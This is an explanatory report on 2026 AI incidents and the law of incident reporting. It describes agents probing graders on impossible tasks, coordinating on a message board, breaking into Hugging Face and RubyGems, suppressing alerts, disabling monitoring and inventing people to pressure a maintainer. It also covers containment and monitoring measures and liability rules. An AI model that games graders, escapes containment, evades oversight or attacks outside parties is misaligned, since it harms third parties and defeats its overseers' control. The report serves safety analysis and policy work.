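| Impossible tasks | Many | Some runs wrongly appeared to be impossible |
| Result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Most serious attempts failed |

In the worst of AISI's cases, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's agents didn't have to break out of anything, so weak isolation can't be the reason agents attack outsiders, though it determines how far they get.

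METR's findings support the scoring as the most direct motive at OpenAI, and impossible tasks seem to have made that motive much stronger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when they had more time to reason. An agent that can't succeed honestly, and loses by giving up, has a strong reason to study the grader. OpenAI found that training had strengthened this habit, because agents that probed their surroundings for shortcuts had sometimes earned higher scores. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

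Checks on how an agent got its answer are meant to discourage cheating, but in this test, expecting one may also have made the cheating worse. Agents that already had the right flags kept going because they mistakenly expected the grader to run such a check, and they went from calculating the flags to breaking in. This effect is only plausible, because nobody has rerun the test with agents that expect no check.

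### Whether the test was a reversal

The test caused a hack, but whether it was a reversal also depends on the attacks it helped to prevent. A test like ExploitGym is meant to prevent attacks by helping a developer judge how strong a released model's safeguards need to be. That benefit was unusually small here, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. For the July runs alone, a reversal is the most natural reading.

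Agents in other OpenAI work were already misusing exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, when they created a private dataset repository on the platform and a relay for reaching the internet. Cancelling ExploitGym would not have removed that tendency, and a later training run might have produced a similar break-in. Nobody has estimated how many attacks dangerous-capability tests prevent in general, so the claim that they do more harm than good is unproven.

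The attack did limited damage. Hugging Face had to investigate, rebuild servers and replace credentials, and the agents also misused accounts on other services. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) points out that the same behaviour could have done much more harm in a hospital or a power grid.

OpenAI learned from the break-in that its models could find and combine unknown flaws in a real company's defences, and that agents with separate tasks could organise themselves to do it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The rest of the world had seen nothing like it, but OpenAI had already seen its agents exchange messages and reach the internet in May and take over the package service in June. It could have learned most of what the break-in revealed about the agents' behaviour from those episodes, which harmed no one else, and the new information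 was mainly how far the agents could get.

The test also produced little useful information for the risk it created. ExploitGym is supposed to measure what an agent can do alone with a particular flaw, but these agents were pooling their work and could calculate the answers. A score from such a run is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent can work alone or exploit a particular flaw.

### What biosafety suggests about containment

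Biologists have faced this problem for decades, because a laboratory that studies a dangerous pathogen can also release it. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where an institute studied the disease and a company made vaccines against it. The outbreak strain matched one in use there, and investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. The laboratories had elaborate containment, but they depended on shared drains that were in poor repair. OpenAI's package service played much the same role in the 2026 test.

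Laboratories choose one of four containment levels before work begins, based on how dangerous the organism is. Governments have also asked whether experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous should be done at all. In 2014 the United States paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review that weighs a project's risks against its benefits.

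In some respects, AI tests need more caution than laboratory work with dangerous viruses. OpenAI's agents spent days searching for a gap in their containment and told one another what they found, which a virus can't do. A laboratory also usually has a fair idea of how dangerous its organism is, while a developer runs a capability test to find out how dangerous its model is. On the other hand, a misbehaving model is easier to stop than an outbreak, because the developer can switch it off as long as no copy has escaped.

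Several rules follow for tests that lower a model's safeguards:

- Set the containment for the strongest ability the model might turn out to have. Results from the previous model are a minimum.
- Treat every service that agents can reach as part of the boundary, especially if they share it.
- Watch the test while it runs, and give the people watching the authority to stop it. After a breach, keep the test closed until someone understands what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI repaired a flaw in early July and restarted within days, with the motive intact.
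- Check that the tasks are possible, and let an agent report a broken one without losing by it.
- Ask beforehand whether the result is worth the danger. Long runs with many agents give a better estimate of a model's maximum ability, but they also gave OpenAI's agents the time and the company they needed.

### What testers have changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package service from that research environment. It locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training of that model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

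OpenAI's new rules resemble the ones above. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also adding graders that reward models for identifying a broken task and stopping.

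This last change reflects a shift in how OpenAI understood the incident. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Better sandboxes would have been enough to fix a security problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models, and was monitoring every internal use that involved tools. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, this required about 20% more computing during development.

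Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models reached real organisations. AISI used to allow internet access in such tests by default, but its testers now have to justify it each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. According to The Decoder, METR wants every AI company to keep a systematic log of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

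## Legal liability and the reporting of AI incidents

METR wants every AI company to keep an incident log, which would help engineers avoid repeating mistakes but would also help anyone who sues the company. Legal liability, the obligation to pay for harm one has caused, is a safeguard because it gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but it can also make them reluctant to look for problems or record what they find.

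### How a record becomes evidence

In the United States, people who blame an AI system for an injury usually sue for compensation under tort law, often for negligence. They have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The company holds most of the evidence, but courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, covers test results, incident reports, emails and chat messages. Requests for legal advice are generally exempt, but a company can't hide a fact by telling its lawyer about it.

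Suppose an engineer reports in March that a chatbot has encouraged two users to harm themselves, the company does nothing, and a third user dies in June. The report helps the family show that the chatbot can cause this kind of harm. It also proves that the company knew about the danger, which makes its inaction look much worse. That knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant has behaved outrageously, for example with reckless indifference to other people's safety. Without the report, the family might still win, but probably with more difficulty and for less money.

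Deleting an incident report is risky because courts penalise companies that destroy evidence when they expect a lawsuit. A company that cares only about its legal exposure is therefore safest if it never writes the report. American evidence law generally stops plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things, but most courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

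Plaintiffs already use AI companies' own words against them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had been "overly supportive but disingenuous", along with warnings from the company's safety researchers, to argue that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who had reported a user for abuse. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing, and that reply is now part of her case. Florida's attorney general accuses the company of disregarding repeated warnings from internal and external experts. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks up to $10,000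 per violation.

Warnings about the future can serve the same purpose. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Liability is unlikely to stop companies from making such statements, because securities law requires them to tell investors about serious risks, but they can more easily avoid writing internal incident reports.

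### When an investigation pays for itself

A simple model shows when a company that cares only about money would investigate. Suppose it suspects a fault in its product and would fix any fault it found. Investigating pays if

p(s − f − qD) > c

where p is the chance of finding a fault, s the liability the company saves by fixing it, f the cost of the fix, and c the cost of investigating. D stands for the extra damages if a court learns that the company knew about the fault, and q is the chance that the record reaches court. That can happen even after a fix, because people harmed earlier can still sue.

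The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars. In every row p is 0.2, f is 5 and c is 1.

| Situation | Left side of the formula | Does investigating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| s = 30, D = 50, q = 0.3 | 0.2 × (30 − 5 − 15) = 2 | Yes |
| s = 30, D = 100, q = 0.3 | 0.2 × (30 − 5 − 30) = −1 | No |
| s = 30, D = 100, q = 0.05 | 0.2 × (30 − 5 − 5) = 4 | Yes |
| No liability at all | 0.2 × (0 − 5 − 0) = −1 | No |

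With a 30% chance that the record reaches court, the company stops investigating once D exceeds about 67. If the 30 million it would save in liability equals the harm its victims would suffer, an investigation is worth 0.2 × (30 − 5) − 1 = 4 million to society. D doesn't affect this value, because damages only transfer money between parties. So in the second row the company skips an investigation that would have benefited society.

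The last row shows why abolishing liability wouldn't help. Liability creates both a saving for the company from fixing faults (s) and a risk from knowing about them (qD). If a new law raised s and D in the same proportion, investigating would become more attractive where s is larger than qD, as in the first row, and less attractive where s is smaller. In the second row the two are equal, so the law would change nothing. Keeping reports out of court, as in the third row, lowers q without changing s.

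The model leaves out other reasons companies investigate, including that faulty products lose customers and that many employees want to know what went wrong. Even where liability does suppress investigations, it increases harm overall only if the undiscovered faults do more harm than the other precautions it encourages prevent.

### Negligence and strict liability

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits gives makers of dangerous products another reason not to investigate them too closely, in addition to the bad publicity that bad findings bring. A company can cite its investigations as proof of reasonable care, but the records of those investigations may also show that its product caused the harm and that it knew of the risk. Lawyers have long seen this problem in cases about toxic chemicals.

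Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI. Regulators can require carmakers and chemical companies to test their products and report hazards, which counteracts the incentive to stay ignorant, but AI developers face far fewer such requirements. Society also relies unusually heavily on AI companies to discover the risks, because they have so much of the expertise and the newest technology.

Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to reduce the problem but not solve it. Under this rule a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so plaintiffs don't need evidence of carelessness. But evidence of bad conduct could still lead to punitive damages, and juries would probably still award more for pain and suffering because of it. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation alone can be too weak an incentive to take care.

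Strict liability may also increase the legal risk of keeping records that show a product caused an injury. Plaintiffs still have to prove causation, and doing so wins them most of the case. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used the model in an attack. If it publishes the weights, victims will often be unable to tell which model the hacker used. Both strict liability and negligence therefore reward publishing, which is the riskier choice. But under negligence, unlike strict liability, a court can also penalise the developer for making that choice without a good reason.

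Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, replies that negligence law requires victims to prove too much. Someone hurt by a chatbot's bad advice may be able to show that the developer skipped a safety test, but they would also have to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace why the model produced the advice. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the rules on proving causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. That is a reasonable reply where such evidence exists, but relaxing the rules makes a company's internal records even more useful to plaintiffs, and so gives the company more reason not to create them.

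Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislators could consider:

- A developer who loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired credible independent experts to investigate risks of that kind periodically.
- After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors would be personally liable if it had hired no such experts.
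- After a catastrophe, the company or its leaders would face penalties if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

The first of these makes a company pay extra damages for failing to discover a fault. In the second row of the table, the company prefers not to investigate. If an undiscovered fault leads to a successful lawsuit 30% of the time, extra damages of more than about 33 million would make investigating worthwhile again.

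But all four proposals depend on somebody suing and winning. Because near misses injure nobody, they rarely lead to lawsuits, and a company could keep ignoring them at no extra cost. Ramakrishnan doubts that any adjustment to liability would be enough and argues that government or independent experts need the legal power to check developers' investigations before harm occurs.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

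Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Companies and governments were meant to contribute their own records, as airlines and aviation authorities do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames much of this on liability. Incident records document harm, which plaintiffs have to prove. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction while about two thousand similar suits were pending, which made the risk hard for company lawyers to ignore.

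Companies still collect information about failures. McGregor describes user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws as "incident analogues", which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. They may be good enough for fixing a particular bug, but they are less useful for learning how often a type of failure injures people, because nobody has recorded the injury.

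McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. He thinks governments should start with security incidents, where companies are already used to sharing information, and extend the system to other harms later. He sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the relevant terms and prepare for federal incident reporting.

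The advice to companies would let each one learn from its own failures, but other companies, researchers and the public would learn little from them. It would also give lawyers more control over what engineers write down. McGregor has unusual experience of the subject, but he bases his explanation on that experience, not on a comparison of companies facing different levels of legal risk. Embarrassment or competition could also explain why companies stay silent.

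### California's suit against OpenAI

The legal fight over the Hugging Face attack is partly about how much a company has to reveal. OpenAI and METR reported on the attack in August 2026, and California opened a formal investigation in September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the state served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of that month. On 16 November it sued.

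The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

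The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms.

OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement, in which OpenAI lists its two published reports, its notices to affected organisations, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour,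 and says it has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between 80 incidents and 27 in that statement.

That difference could have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions or undisclosed incidents that affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a list of the incidents, but the threat of further lawsuits is an obvious reason for its lawyers to advise against it.

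The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A count based on how many customers OpenAI misled could be far higher. The state also wants court orders changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. These may well matter more to the company than the penalties.

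OpenAI's own publications have become evidence against it. As Boone recounts, the attorney general cites an October report in which OpenAI revealed that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers considering whether to publish similar findings will have noticed. California is not the only party suing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight suits that state attorneys general announced on a single day in October, which share lawyers and long identical passages, as well as five private suits. A damaging document that emerges in one case can increase the damages in others.

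Yet the public might never have learned of the 80 incidents if the state had not investigated. OpenAI also published its most detailed account of the attack when lawsuits against it were already common. Nobody knows whether it would have revealed more or less without the risk of being sued, so the case can't show that liability reduced disclosure. The case is consistent with the theory that a company volunteers what it expects to come out anyway and resists handing over the rest, but one company's behaviour over four months is weak evidence.

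### The case for lawsuits

Defenders of liability can cite lawsuits that uncovered a danger that a company and its regulator had both missed. In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia. Her parents sued General Motors, and an engineer working for their lawyer took ignition switches apart and found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. Older switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

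Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds suggesting that private lawsuits have directly helped start car recalls. He sees signs of the same thing in AI. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of its own safety staff. Plaintiffs have a strong reason to look for evidence of such conduct, because juries award more when a defendant's conduct looks worse. They would have somewhat less reason under strict liability, where they can win without that evidence.

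Liability also rewards testing, which it is said to discourage. In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI cited its testing before and after release as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. A company that had done no testing could not have made that argument. Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing will protect them in court, which gives cautious employees an argument that executives have to take seriously.

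The General Motors case also supports the critics of liability. GM hired an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall the cars. Employees told him they had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. A lawsuit later exposed the defect and may have gotten the cars off the road sooner, but the fear of lawsuits may have helped to hide the defect until then. If employees had taken better notes, GM might have recalled the cars years earlier.

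### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has tried to encourage incident reports while keeping penalties. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

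The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first invited pilots to report their mistakes to the agency itself, but many didn't trust it because it could suspend their licences. Since 1976 pilots have sent the reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing anything. A pilot who files within ten days also avoids a fine or suspension for breaking a rule, provided the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection applies only to FAA penalties, so it doesn't protect an airline from passengers' lawsuits.

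NASA has received more than two million reports, so the promise evidently persuades people to write. It is harder to say whether the system has prevented crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but the FAA also ordered airlines to install ground-proximity alarms after the TWA crash, and engines, training and navigation have improved. The reports also don't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to send in.

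In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents and promised them confidentiality and immunity from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also penalised people who failed to report, so the increase can't be credited to immunity alone. But it is strong evidence that most incidents had gone unreported, and that requiring people to report incidents while protecting them when they do can lead to more reports.

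The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send analyses of their errors to specialist organisations and keeps those analyses out of most court cases. It doesn't shield the underlying facts, so the patient's lawyers can still obtain the medical record. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with such an organisation. Of those, 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped them prevent similar events, but the survey didn't measure injuries to patients.

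Such a privilege can also help hide negligence, because a hospital that can move documents into a protected file has an incentive to put as much there as possible. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful incidents at hospitals, and one hospital group argued that the federal law allowed it to withhold some of them. The state's supreme court rejected the argument in 2017, partly because state law already required hospitals to keep those records.

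Some hospitals have tried openness without any new immunity. From 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, apologising, and offering compensation when it judged its care to have been at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the periods before and after the full programme started:

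| Monthly rate per 100,000 patient visits | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |

Average liability costs fell by more than half. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals did use comparison hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal costs were better than at the comparison hospitals for some of the four and worse for none. The results suggest that hospital lawyers had overestimated the cost of candour (D in the investigation model). AI companies might be making the same mistake, though a hospital's admission usually concerns one patient, while an AI company's could support thousands of claims.

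Protecting only the apology seems to do less. Most American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, though many of these laws cover expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) compares states as the laws came into force, using an insurer's records covering 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons. Doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery were more likely to be sued afterwards, and the average payment rose. This is probably because an apology can alert a patient to an error they would not otherwise have noticed, and the patient can then look for other evidence. If the laws were meant to reduce lawsuits, they had the opposite effect for these doctors. The result is also a reason not to assume that a company will pay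 less just because a court can't read its incident report.

Individuals who report problems with AI have a few protections. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Outside researchers have less protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise protects the people who find faults, but it does not make companies less reluctant to record them. Aviation's rules on official accident investigations may be more useful for that. Congress has barred plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a suit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collect.

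### Two opposite proposals

Legislators have received some proposals to make liability for AI disasters much stricter and others to make it much weaker. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for strict liability. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that the bill would apply to companies that train or control the most powerful general models, and only if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, or caused major disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers who publish a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms.

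The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Its bill would remove the need to prove it, so records linking a model to particular harms would matter more than they do now, and records of carelessness would matter less. The bill allows harm to be added up over twelve months, which could give a company a reason not to total its smaller incidents.

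Strict liability also loses force when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three levels of precaution. The table works out what each would cost in expectation, in millions of dollars, including the precautions themselves:

| Precautions | Their cost | Remaining risk | Total if the developer can lose only its assets | Total if it had to pay for all the harm |
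|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but under strict liability the developer saves money by choosing the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers a better incentive, because one that takes good precautions might not have to pay damages. On these numbers that is only partly true. If courts accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable care, the developer would spend 50 on them to avoid a total cost of 60. If courts required the comprehensive ones, it would still choose the basic level and risk being held liable.

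Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, takes the opposite approach. It would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for disasters on a similar scale, provided they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Supporters can say that this rewards openness, and the public might learn something from the reports.

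The exception for recklessness could undo this. Courts usually call someone reckless for knowingly disregarding a serious risk. A developer that never investigated would probably keep the shield, while one that investigated, found a danger and fixed it inadequately could lose the shield because its own records show it knew. In the investigation model, the shield reduces s almost to zero for undiscovered faults but leaves D in place for known ones, so the left side is negative however little the investigation costs. A protection modelled on aviation would cover the report but leave the company liable for the harm.

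## Disclosure duties that reward testing less or reporting narrowly

Even a developer with no fear of lawsuits can have a reason not to learn how dangerous its model is. Some laws and company policies require a developer that finds a danger to report it, add an expensive safeguard or delay a release. The developer can avoid some of these duties by testing less, or by narrowly reading the definition of what triggers them when it does find a problem. If enough developers do this, disclosure duties meant to inform governments about dangerous AI could leave those governments knowing less than they would with no duty at all.

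### When a weak test is cheaper

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A quick test would detect the ability 40% of the time, and a thorough test, which costs $1 million more, would detect it 90% of the time. Neither raises false alarms. The safeguards would cost the developer $20 million. With these invented figures, the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars are:

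| Rule | Quick test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required only if a test finds the ability | 4 | 10 |
| The same, but missing the ability costs the developer another 30 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Safeguards required unless a thorough test finds nothing | 20 | 10 |

If a developer must add safeguards only when a test finds a danger, the quick test is cheaper because it usually misses the danger. It leads to safeguards 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), compared with 45% for the thorough test. Thorough testing becomes cheaper once a missed danger would cost the developer more than $24 million. Thorough testing is also cheaper if safeguards are required by default, because it is then the only way to avoid paying for them.

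The example considers only how much effort a developer puts into testing. A model may also underperform of its own accord, and even a developer who wants accurate results may miss this. The example also leaves out ordinary reasons to test well, such as wanting to know what the product can do.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about three months to do that many. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

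A developer can't escape this threshold by testing badly, because it counts computing operations and doesn't measure danger. But someone may find a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computing, so the law requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027.

The duty to report incidents depends much more on what the developer finds. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

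- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
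- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

So under the first of these, if someone stole a copy of the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless somebody got hurt.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't discover it has no deadline to meet. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents, but they write it themselves. The reporting form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use.

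*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was injured, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company. However, it was doubtful whether the attack "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", since it did limited damage and was several steps removed from mass casualties. California later took a similar view, saying that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

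Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether it poses a higher risk, until someone has investigated. A report is meant to start that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer needs the findings to know whether it must report. A developer that would rather not report can usually find some part of the definition to dispute.

The rule on internal use is the clearest example of a duty that rewards testing less. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. A developer that does a single superficial assessment can comply with one reassuring page, whereas five thorough assessments would give it five sets of findings to summarise.

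The developer can't simply stop assessing these risks, because its framework has to explain how it deals with them. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that each failure to follow that framework can bring a fine of up to a million dollars. But the law sets no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. They infer this from how such rules work and don't name a company that has done it.

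The advocacy group ARI similarly complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The summaries are also confidential. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Confidentiality makes a candid assessment less risky for the developer, but it also prevents outside experts from noticing a poor one.

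### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

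The European Commission reads this definition broadly. Its 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems counts harm as indirect when, for example, a doctor relies on a system's mistaken reading of a scan and a patient suffers. For the most capable general models, the Commission has also approved a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own list doesn't mention. Kodama and Chen give its deadlines:

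| Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories must also send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. A break-in that injures nobody can be reportable in Europe but not in California.

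It is less clear whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on one already on the market. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI was required to notify them, or whether it would have been if every agent had run on the research model. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with one another.

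The EU deals with weak testing more directly than California does. Signatories of the code promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a test understates what a model can do. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories' testers should have enough computing power and staff, and access to helpful-only versions of the model where these exist and security permits. The code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release. Developers should also use outside evaluators for each new model unless they can class it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. That exception gives a developer some reason to prefer tests on which the new model looks no more capable than the old one. The Commission was due to begin enforcing these standards only in August 2026, so little is known about how strict it will be.

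### Two attacks that took months to come out

RubyGems is a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May 2026, its maintainers stopped accepting new users after receiving large numbers of malicious packages. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the month's total at more than 2,000 packages.

Nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until September, when three independent investigators published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). They concluded that agents inside the company were responsible. The agents ran their own code on a related documentation site and tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw. The investigators don't know whether the agents got any keys.

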